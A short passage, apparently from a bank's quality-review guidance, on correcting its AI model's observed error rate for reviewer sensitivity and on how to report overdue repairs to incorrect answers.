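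The bank could add the conversation from 22 September, which a reviewer wrongly passed, to the three errors in the sample, but it should not then divide the total of four by the reviewers' sensitivity. That division already allows for errors that reviewers missed, so this would count the missed error twice.

Managers need to see reviewer sensitivity next to the observed error rate, because that rate also falls when reviewers miss more errors. If the observed rate fell from 1.0% to 0.7% while sensitivity fell from 70% to 50%, the corrected rate would still be 1.4%, and the assistant would be no better.

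For overdue repairs, the report should count the days from the original deadline, even if someone has agreed to an extension. It should also state whether the assistant is still answering questions on the subject. A late repair to the transfer fee answer takes up staff time, because staff are answering those questions themselves. Adding the missing condition to the annual fee waiver answer is more urgent if customers are still getting the incomplete version.
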